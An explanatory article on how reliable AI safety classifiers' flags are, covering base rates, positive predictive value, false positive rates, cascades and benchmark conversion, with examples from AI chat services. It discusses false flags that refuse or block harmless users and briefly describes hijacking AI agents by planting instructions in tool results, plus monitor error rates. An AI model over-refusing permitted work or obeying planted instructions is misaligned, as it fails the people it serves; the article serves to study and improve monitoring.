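# How reliable is a safety classifier's flag? Positive predictive value, base rates and threshold validation

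## What is a safety trigger, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Companies that run AI chat services handle far more conversations than people could read, so they use software to check them first. A safety classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that estimates whether a conversation contains something the operator wants to catch, such as a request for help with a biological weapon or signs that a user is thinking of suicide. What the operator wants to catch is called the target condition. When the estimate reaches a threshold that the operator set in advance, the classifier raises a flag, which sets off an action. The classifier, threshold and action together make up a safety trigger.

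### From a conversation to a flag

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes a long list of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe is a kind of classifier that works directly on these activations and needs little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to detect dangerous exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result, z, can be any number, so the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a score between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the exchange is harmful.

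A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so during training Cunningham and colleagues average z over a window of consecutive tokens. Suppose that in a window of 16 tokens, fifteen have z = −4 and one has z = +6. That one token would score 0.998 on its own, but the average z is about −3.4, which gives a score of 0.03. In live use they replace the window with a running average, so that the system has to store only one number from token to token.

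The threshold turns this continuous score into a yes or no. With a threshold of 0.5, an exchange whose score peaks at 0.49 goes through, while one that peaks at 0.51 is cut off. The peak decides the outcome because the probe produces a new score at every token as the answer appears, and a single score over the threshold stops the rest of the answer.

Anthropic's production system uses a cascade of two classifiers, a probe followed by a larger classifier. When the probe's score passes a first threshold, the larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's z plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran this cascade alongside the live service in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier (55,000 queries per million), and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal (500 per million). A flag rate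 for a cascade is therefore ambiguous unless the stage is specified.

Some automated detection involves no score. Hash matching compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of abuse images that people have already identified (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). Either the fingerprint matches or it doesn't. A new image has no fingerprint on file, so a classifier has to estimate whether it shows abuse. Operators can use a classifier's score to rank items as well as to flag them. OpenAI released an image classifier in November 2026 whose risk scores help reviewers decide which images to examine first, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

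### What a flag sets off

The actions below run roughly from mild to severe.

1. A support banner. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that detects talk of suicide or self-harm. When it fires, a banner appears that directs the user to a helpline, a trained professional or resources in the user's own country. The banner blocks nothing.
2. Fallback, which means handing the request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page, Claude Opus 5.5 passes flagged dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, much as Claude Fable 5 does with its own biology flags. The user sees a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered.
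3. Refusal. The same help page describes a classifier for attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Here no weaker model steps in, and the request simply fails.
4. Human review. In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company describes how trained staff examine a flagged conversation or account together with the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of policy or pass the case up for closer study.
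5. Account suspension. If a Claude.ai user mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables the account once it has confirmed that the owner is a minor.
6. A report to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It also reports child abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children: 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, by the count in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* pages.

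The order is not strict. The user may never notice a review, but it means that a stranger reads a private conversation, which some people would mind more than a refusal. One trigger can also lead to several actions in turn. Business Standard reports that when ChatGPT flags an attempt to obtain or generate sexual material involving children, it removes the conversation, shows a warning and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to law enforcement.

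Counts of such actions are hard to interpret on their own. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure. Either a careful or a careless process could produce 200 referrals. Telling them apart requires knowing how many people the process did not refer and how many of those it referred were dangerous.

### Four possible outcomes

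A conversation either has the target condition or lacks it, and the classifier either flags the conversation or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a service has one million conversations, of which 100 have the target condition. The classifier flags 90 of those 100 and 1% of the remaining 999,900.

| | Target condition present | Target condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
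| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 9,999 (false positives) | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 989,901 (true negatives) | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Every rate that matters for a safety trigger is one number in this table divided by another. Several of these rates have two or three names because medicine and computer science named them separately.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
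|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence | Share of all conversations that have the target condition | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Sensitivity, recall or true positive rate | Share of conversations with the condition that the classifier flags | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of conversations without the condition that the classifier leaves alone | 989,901 / 999,900 = 99% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of conversations without the condition that the classifier flags; one minus specificity | 9,999 / 999,900 = 1% |
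| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | Share of flagged conversations that have the condition | 90 / 10,089 |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged conversations that lack the condition | 989,901 / 989,911 = 99.999% |
| Flag rate | Share of all conversations that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly | 10,089 / 1,000,000 = 1.01% |

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column of the first table, and they describe how the classifier treats conversations whose true status is already known. Someone who doesn't know the true status needs the two predictive values, which are each calculated from one row and give the probability that a flag, or the lack of one, is correct. The two kinds of measure are easy to confuse. "The classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations" sounds like "1% of the flags are wrong", but the first divides the 9,999 false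 flags by the 999,900 harmless conversations, and the second would divide them by all 10,089 flags.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless here. The classifier in the example gets 989,991 of its million verdicts right, or 99.0%, but a program that never flagged anything would get 99.99% right while catching nobody.

An operator watching a live service sees only the row totals, which are the numbers of queries flagged and not flagged. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured is a figure of this kind. At that rate, a million queries produce 500 flags, so at most 500 can be false positives, but the rate doesn't show how many of the 500 deserved refusal or how many harmful queries got through. To fill in the columns, the operator needs a reference label for each conversation, a judgement by people or a stronger model that the operator treats as the truth.

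Lowering a classifier's threshold turns some false negatives into true positives, but it also turns some true negatives into false positives. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says in a footnote that, for mental health, the company has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. A better classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Business Standard reports that in OpenAI's early internal tests, the new image classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% and still found roughly as many abusive ones as the existing system. The same number of true positives among 52% as many flags means a PPV about 1.9 times as high, which fits the company's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

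Each rate is also an average, so it can hide a group for which the classifier works badly. OpenAI published test results for that image classifier by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues note that its main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images of Black children, roughly two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. The gap may differ outside the test, depending on how closely the test images resemble real ones.

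### Messages, conversations and users

The example counts conversations, but it could also have counted messages, sessions or users, which would have changed every rate in the table.

OpenAI's 2025 estimates for ChatGPT show how much the base rate can depend on whether users or messages are counted. About 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. The definition is the same, but the base rate is seven times higher for users because one such message among many ordinary ones is enough for a user to be counted. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, can't be compared in the same way because the user figure covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the message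 figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per conversation or per user. Suppose the million conversations come from 100,000 users with ten each, and the false positive rate is 1% per conversation. If false flags fell at random, a user with ten harmless conversations would have a 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, chance of at least one flag. Real false flags probably cluster, since a virologist who sets off a biology classifier once is likely to set it off again. In the extreme case, all 9,999 false flags would fall on about 1,000 users, who would be flagged in every conversation, and the false positive rate per user would be 1%. Sensitivity also rises when counted per user. If each harmful conversation has a 90% chance of being flagged and misses are independent, a user with three of them has only a 1 in 1,000 chance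 of avoiding a flag. An operator who suspends accounts therefore needs per-user rates, which can't be calculated from per-message rates without some knowledge of how the flags cluster.

A classifier may also score more text than the unit suggests. Anthropic explains that the checks on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything in the model's input, including memory, files and web search results, so the classifier can flag a request because of words the user never typed. If the user then switches back to the stronger model while the original request is still in the conversation, the same text may trigger the classifier again, which adds a second flag to a count of requests but not to a count of conversations.

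Some target conditions appear only across multiple messages. OpenAI notes that a message can look harmless by itself while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several conversations, is worrying. Someone who labels such messages one by one will correctly mark each as harmless, so the table will show no false negatives even if the classifier missed the pattern.

### The label and the condition

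A classifier learns from labeled examples and can at best reproduce their labels, which may not match what the operator cares about.

Anthropic's self-harm classifier flags conversations that suggest suicidal thoughts and also flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. A novelist drafting such a scene will therefore see a banner with a phone number. That flag is a true positive by the classifier's label, but a false positive if the aim is to identify people at risk. The mismatch does little harm when the flag only displays a banner, but it would do much more if the flag closed accounts.

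Labels can also be coarser than the decisions a classifier has to make. Cunningham and colleagues label whole exchanges, but their probe has to score an answer while it is still being written. Two exchanges might share the same innocent opening, with one labelled "harmful" because it later turns to weapons and the other labelled "harmless". Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error towards the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. The opening then has almost no effect on the training error, so its score can stay low.

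Reference labels can also be unreliable because the people who supply them disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They were rating responses rather than users, but judging from a few messages whether a stranger is manic is probably no easier.

Whether a flag is correct can depend on which condition it is meant to detect, as a case from Canada shows. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account and sent it to human review. The company banned the account for breaking its usage policy but did not alert the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The account belonged to the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told a Canadian minister in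 a letter that the company had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it discovered it today. The flag was a true positive for a policy violation. For a danger that the police should know about, the same conversations made it a false positive under the 2025 criteria and make it a true positive under the 2026 criteria.

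## How likely is it that a flag is right?

The classifier in the running example flags 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are right, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.9%. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so flagging 1% of them produces over a hundred times as many flags as the harmful conversations do.

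### From counts to a formula

Take N conversations. Of these, N × base rate have the target condition, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. These are the true positives. The other N × (1 − base rate) conversations lack the condition, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to its false positive rate (FPR). Dividing the true positives by all the flags makes N cancel out:

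PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

In the example, true positives are 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 of all inputs and false positives are 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.009999, so PPV is 0.00009 / 0.010089, or 0.9%. With an FPR of 0.1%, PPV would be 8.3%, and with an FPR of 0.01%, it would be 47%.

The denominator of PPV is the flag rate, which an operator can observe directly. Anthropic's weapons cascade flagged 500 queries per million. If 100 queries per million were harmful and the cascade flagged 90 of them, its PPV would be 90 / 500, or 18%. If only 10 per million were harmful and it flagged 9, its PPV would be 1.8%. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so an operator also needs an estimate of the base rate to work out the PPV.

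The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, and it becomes simpler in odds. Odds compare the cases that have the condition with the cases that lack it, so a base rate of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. Among flagged conversations, the odds are the true positives divided by the false positives, which gives:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity / FPR)

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by FPR, or how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a harmful conversation than a harmless one. Here it is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so a flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 90, from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, or about 1:111. That is a probability of about 1 in 112, the same 0.9% as before.

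### How low the false positive rate has to be

The table gives the PPV of a classifier with 90% sensitivity.

| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% | FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

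Nearly the same numbers recur along the diagonals because, when the condition is rare, a tenfold drop in the FPR offsets a tenfold drop in the base rate. A flag is more likely right than wrong when sensitivity × base rate exceeds FPR × (1 − base rate). For a rare condition, 1 − base rate is almost 1, so the FPR has to be less than roughly sensitivity × base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, the FPR has to be below 0.009%, or fewer than about one false flag per 11,000 harmless conversations.

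*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) states the same limit as a minimum likelihood ratio. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the ratio must be at least (1 − base rate) / base rate, which is 32 at a base rate of 3%, 99 at 1% and 9,999 at 1 in 10,000. The paper covers software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial, and it puts the likelihood ratios of current tools at roughly 2 to 6. In data on 4,743 people from one Florida county, the "high risk" flag of the COMPAS tool had a ratio of 4.3 and was right 47% of the time, at a base rate of 17.3%. At a base rate of 3%, which is closer to the usual rate of violent rearrest before trial, a flag with the same ratio would be right 12% of the time.

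Pollanen also proves that recalibration can't raise this limit. Recalibrating means rescaling the scores so that, for example, a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of the condition. If rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, each old threshold has an equivalent new one that flags exactly the same people, so the sensitivity and FPR are unchanged. The scores become more accurate as probabilities, but the classifier doesn't get better at separating the two groups.

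### Why specificity matters more than sensitivity

PPV depends on sensitivity and FPR only through their ratio, so doubling the sensitivity would help as much as halving the FPR. But a sensitivity of 90% can't double, and raising it to 100% would lift the PPV in the running example only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% instead would remove nine-tenths of the false flags and lift the PPV to 8.3%.

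A classifier can lose half its sensitivity and still have a higher PPV if its FPR falls enough. With a sensitivity of 45% and an FPR of 0.1%, the PPV would be 4.3%, nearly five times the original figure, but the classifier would miss 55 harmful conversations instead of 10.

Tests of real detectors show the same effect. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares how well language models detect bad citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations were bad, only 4.0% of the flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer bad citations but raises far fewer false alarms, so 9.3% of its flags would be right. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, combining several detectors lowered the PPV. At a base rate of 1%, a single detector, AIDE-ProGAN, would have a PPV of 57%. The ensemble, whose FPR was 9.4 times higher, would have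 a PPV of 13%.

Unflagged conversations are almost always harmless, but that is little evidence of how well the classifier works. In the running example, the classifier misses ten harmful conversations among the 989,911 it doesn't flag, so 99.999% of unflagged conversations are harmless. If the classifier were switched off, the figure would still be 99.99%, the share of all conversations that are harmless. Comparing the risk before and after the check is more useful. The chance that a conversation is harmful falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000 when the classifier doesn't flag it, a tenfold reduction.

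### Base rate neglect

People often estimate the reliability of a positive result without taking the base rate into account, an error called base rate neglect. The best-known evidence comes from Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*. He asked physicians for the probability that a patient had breast cancer after a positive mammogram, given a prior probability of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and an FPR of about 10%. Around 95 out of 100 answered roughly 75%. Out of 1,000 such patients, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, while 99 of the 990 without cancer also test positive. The right answer is therefore 8 / 107, or 7.5%. (The version given by the Association for Psychological Science has an FPR of 9.6%, which makes it 7.7%.)

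Eddy's sample was informal, but the physicians' answer of 75% is close to the test's sensitivity. This suggests that they confused the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result.

Researchers later put a similar question to 24 German doctors, with a prior of 0.8%, a sensitivity of 90% and an FPR of 7%. The right answer is about 9%. Lecture material from UC San Diego reports that eight of the doctors said 90%, eight said between 50% and 80%, and eight said 10% or less. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer then restated the problem in counts, beginning with "eight out of every 1,000 women", and Pannell Discussions' *Reasoning with probabilities* (2011) describes this version as much easier to think about. About seven of the eight women with cancer test positive, and so do about 69 of the 992 without it, so only about seven of the 76 women who test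 positive have cancer.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined this problem in programs that search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about 10 records, so about 20 of the million records are intrusive, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

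If the detector has an FPR of 1 in 100,000 and catches every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms are right. If it catches 70% of intrusions instead, the figure falls to 58%, so a large loss of sensitivity makes a modest difference. Raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 has a much larger effect, leaving about 2% of alarms right. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so at that rate the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones.

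He then compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high, which by his estimate meant that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be right. A few came close to meeting it, but he doubted that they would do as well outside the tests. His base rate was an assumption, and he treated all intrusions as one kind. But many detectors missed the requirement by so much that his conclusion would hold even if the base rate were fairly far off.

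Axelsson also worried about how security officers would respond to false alarms. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. A security officer who has learned to ignore alarms will also ignore the true ones, so the system's effective sensitivity falls below what tests measured. He therefore recommended judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. At his imagined site, an FPR of only 0.1% means 50 false alarms for every real intrusion.

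### Three measures that hide the problem

In the running example, a program that never flags anything beats the classifier on accuracy. Accuracy can also rank two working classifiers in the wrong order. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested the effect of having a language model reason in writing before it decides whether a text is unsafe. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but for one safety classifier, with the threshold set for an FPR of 1%, it cut sensitivity from 40.0% to 13.8%. The likelihood ratio fell from 40 to about 14, so a flag from the more accurate version was much weaker evidence that a text was unsafe.

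A second common measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the base rate. It also covers FPRs from 0 to 100%, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only FPRs below about 0.01% can give a PPV of one half or more. A classifier's performance in that range has almost no effect on its AUC.

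Most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its AUC is good, if attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) evaluates detectors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in what those tools return. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77.1% of the attacks in the test set and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the other sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its PPV would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacked, its PPV would be 0.4%. A published monitoring prompt run on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much more capable model than the trained detectors, had a PPV of 5.4% at the 2% attack rate, below the detector's 7.6%.

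The third misleading figure is precision (PPV) on a balanced benchmark, where half the items are harmful. Test designers include so many because, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need a million items to get 100 harmful ones. But the precision they report then depends on the test set's base rate. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that the same problem affects the F1 score, which combines precision with sensitivity.

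### Converting a benchmark figure

The odds form makes the conversion short. Suppose a classifier has a precision of 90% on a test set that is half harmful.

1. A precision of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 after a flag.
2. The odds before a flag were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9.
3. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds before a flag are 1 to 999.
4. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 999, or 1 to 111, which is a PPV of about 0.9%.

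For a test set that isn't balanced, step 2 divides the odds after a flag by the test set's own odds.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked this relationship against real outcomes. They used a simple program that scanned stock-market prices for sudden moves and treated each one as a sign of a major economic announcement. An official calendar showed which detections were real. They ran the program on three sets of candidate dates.

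| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Flags | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 122 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 596 | 18.3% |

Averaging the first two results would suggest that about 95.5% of the flags in the last set were right, five times the true figure. Huang and colleagues' calculation from the base rate and error rates gave 17.7%. The Federal Reserve dates could not have revealed the problem because they included no false candidates, so even a program that flagged everything would have had a PPV of 100%. The first Fridays did contain the necessary information. There, a flag raised the odds that a candidate was true from 4.6 to 1 to about 10 to 1, a likelihood ratio of only 2.2. Applying that ratio to the last set predicts a PPV of about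 21%, close to the measured one.

A safety product shows the same drop. In a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. On roughly balanced English test sets, the precision of its six detectors ranged from 95.7% to 100%. The detector for social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) had the lowest precision. It caught 92.5% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, so if 1% of messages were harmful, its PPV would be about 18%. Three other detectors made no false flags, but each was tested on fewer than 120 harmless messages, so their true FPR could plausibly be as high as 3.2%. Using the unfavourable end of the uncertainty range for both error rates, Tuzhykov estimated PPVs of 8.3% to 20% across the six detectors at 1% prevalence.

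These conversions assume that the FPR is the same on live traffic as in the test, but the FPR depends on what the harmless items are like. Most of Tuzhykov's harmless items were deliberately difficult, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning, and the service flagged none of the 99 everyday messages on unrelated topics. Ordinary traffic has many more of these everyday messages, so the real PPV could be higher than his figures. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues found that their detector's PPV was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard to tell from attacks.

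Some benchmarks now include PPV calculations. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that try to predict an AI agent's harmful actions, calculates PPV at a stated base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting it for a range of base rates, since operators rarely know the true one. Even when the base rate is unknown, a benchmark can show which of two classifiers would have the higher PPV, provided their error rates stay the same in deployment, because a larger likelihood ratio gives a higher PPV at every base rate.

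### Is a flag that is probably wrong useless?

A classifier with a PPV of 1% can still be useful if the base rate is much lower. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the odds of harm a hundredfold but is still wrong about 99 times in 100. In the running example, a team that read all 10,089 flagged conversations would find 90 of the 100 harmful ones, compared with an expected one if it read the same number chosen at random.

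A low PPV limits what an operator can reasonably do in response to a single flag. Showing a helpline number to 111 people who don't need it may be justified if it reaches one who does, but closing the accounts of 111 innocent users to stop one dangerous user is much harder to defend. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes a similar distinction for phone fraud, where more false alarms may be acceptable if the response is a callback before a large transfer than if it is blocking routine calls.

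A flag with a low PPV can also serve as the first stage of a cascade. Suppose a second classifier, again with a sensitivity of 90% and an FPR of 1%, checks the 10,089 flagged conversations. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, it keeps 81 of the 90 harmful conversations and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, which raises the PPV from 0.9% to 45%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because the second classifier may well wrongly flag the same harmless virology questions as the first. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the 9,999 harmless conversations, about 2,000 false flags would remain and the PPV would be only 3.9%.

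## How rare is the target condition, and how can anyone tell?

The running example assumed that 1 conversation in 10,000 was harmful. The operator of a real service doesn't start out knowing this rate, and has to estimate it from the number of flags or by reading conversations.

### Flag rate, false positive rate and base rate

In the running example, the flag rate is 1.01%, the false positive rate (FPR) is 1% and the base rate is 0.01%. The flag rate and the FPR are almost equal because nearly all conversations are harmless and nearly all flags are false. This makes the two rates easy to confuse, and Anthropic has described the same measurement as both.

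Anthropic's weapons cascade flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues call this a flag rate, meaning the proportion of queries on production traffic that the system refused. Anthropic's web page about the same research, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate (FPR). The paper's description is safer because production traffic includes any harmful queries people sent that month. Both descriptions can be accurate only if practically every flag was false. If half of the 500 flags per million queries were correct, the FPR would be about 0.025%.

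The two documents also differ on the 0.38% reported for the first version of these classifiers, which is the refusal rate on production traffic in the paper but an increase in refusals of harmless queries on the web page. Anthropic's reported 87% drop compares the final system's 0.05% with this 0.38%. But the paper also lists a system of the older design that refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is only 32%. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Refusal rates alone don't show which system is better, because a lower rate can come from fewer false flags or from more missed harmful queries.

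A flag rate does put a ceiling on the positive predictive value (PPV). True positives can't outnumber the harmful conversations, so for N conversations:

PPV = true positives / flags ≤ (base rate × N) / (flag rate × N) = base rate / flag rate

The PPV equals this ceiling multiplied by the sensitivity, so it reaches the ceiling only if the classifier catches every harmful conversation. At a flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 flags per million conversations, the ceiling depends on the base rate as follows.

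| Base rate | Harmful exchanges per million | Highest possible PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 40% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

In the last row, there are at least twice as many harmful exchanges as flags, so the classifier must miss at least half of the harmful exchanges. In the first row, at least 490 of the 500 flags must be wrong, and an operator who trusts the base rate can know this without reading any of the flagged exchanges.

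Little public evidence shows which row is closest to the truth. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company examined 30 days of activity and identified about 35 "distinct research efforts" that were potentially concerning. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the people involved intended harm, and those in its published case studies were working scientists. A count of research efforts can't be compared directly with a flag rate per query. If each effort took 100 exchanges and the service handled a billion exchanges that month (both numbers are invented), the base rate would be 3.5 per million, and the PPV at a 0.05% flag rate could be no higher than 0.7%. The count also excludes any efforts that Anthropic missed.

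### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An operator who knows a classifier's error rates can try to calculate the base rate from the flag rate. The flag rate is the denominator of the PPV formula:

flag rate = sensitivity × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives:

flag rate = FPR + base rate × (sensitivity − FPR)

Subtracting the FPR from both sides and dividing by (sensitivity − FPR) isolates the base rate:

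base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (sensitivity − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening.

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags 1.05% of conversations. The estimated base rate is 0.05 / 89, which is about 0.056%, or roughly 1 in 1,800. But if the FPR is really 1.1%, the estimate becomes −0.05 / 88.9, or about −0.056%, which is impossible. If the FPR is 0.9%, the estimate is 0.17%, three times the original. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. With a sensitivity of 70% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.056% to 0.072%.

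When the condition is rare, the formula subtracts the FPR from a nearly equal flag rate, so a small error in either one can be larger than the difference between them. Such errors matter much less for a common condition. At a flag rate of 10%, changing the FPR from 1% to 1.1% only lowers the estimated base rate from 10.1% to 10.0%. For a rare condition, the operator has to know the FPR very precisely. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 harmless conversations, and even that would barely distinguish a base rate of 0.056% from zero.

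Those harmless conversations also have to resemble the live traffic. Tuzhykov found that the commercial message-screening service wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless English messages in his test but 4.3% of harmless messages originally written in Ukrainian. He suspects the Ukrainian items were harder, since the service wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the messages translated from English, and the uncertainty ranges for the two rates overlap. If an operator applied the 1.3% from the English test to traffic that resembled the harder items, the formula would give a base rate of 3.4% at a sensitivity of 90%, even if every message were harmless.

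The formula is more dependable for setting an upper limit on the base rate. Its result is highest when the FPR is zero, so the base rate can't exceed the flag rate divided by the sensitivity. For a cascade that flags 0.05% of queries and catches 90% of the harmful ones, the limit is about 1 in 1,800. If it catches only half of them, the limit is 1 in 1,000.

### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed signs of possible psychosis or mania. It cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. It also said the estimates might change materially as its methods developed and its users' behaviour changed.

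Hypothetical error rates show how large those changes could be. If a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and an FPR of 0.05% had a raw flag rate of 0.07%, only about 0.02% of users would actually show the signs. If it instead made no false flags but missed half of the affected users, the figure would be 0.14%. Both classifiers would be very accurate by ordinary standards, yet the second estimate is more than six times the first.

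The share also depends on the period measured. Over a year, it would still be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, but about 3.6% if they were different people each week. These figures can't be read as rates of illness, because they are based on signs in conversations, and some people with psychosis will never mention anything that suggests it to a chatbot.

### Reading a random sample

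An operator can estimate the base rate by having people label a random sample of conversations and calculating the share with the target condition. This estimate doesn't depend on the classifier's error rates or on what the classifier can detect.

Random sampling requires a lot of reading when harmful conversations are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains one harmful conversation on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If reviewers find none in a random sample of 30,000, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the base rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Reading that many conversations at one minute each takes 500 hours.

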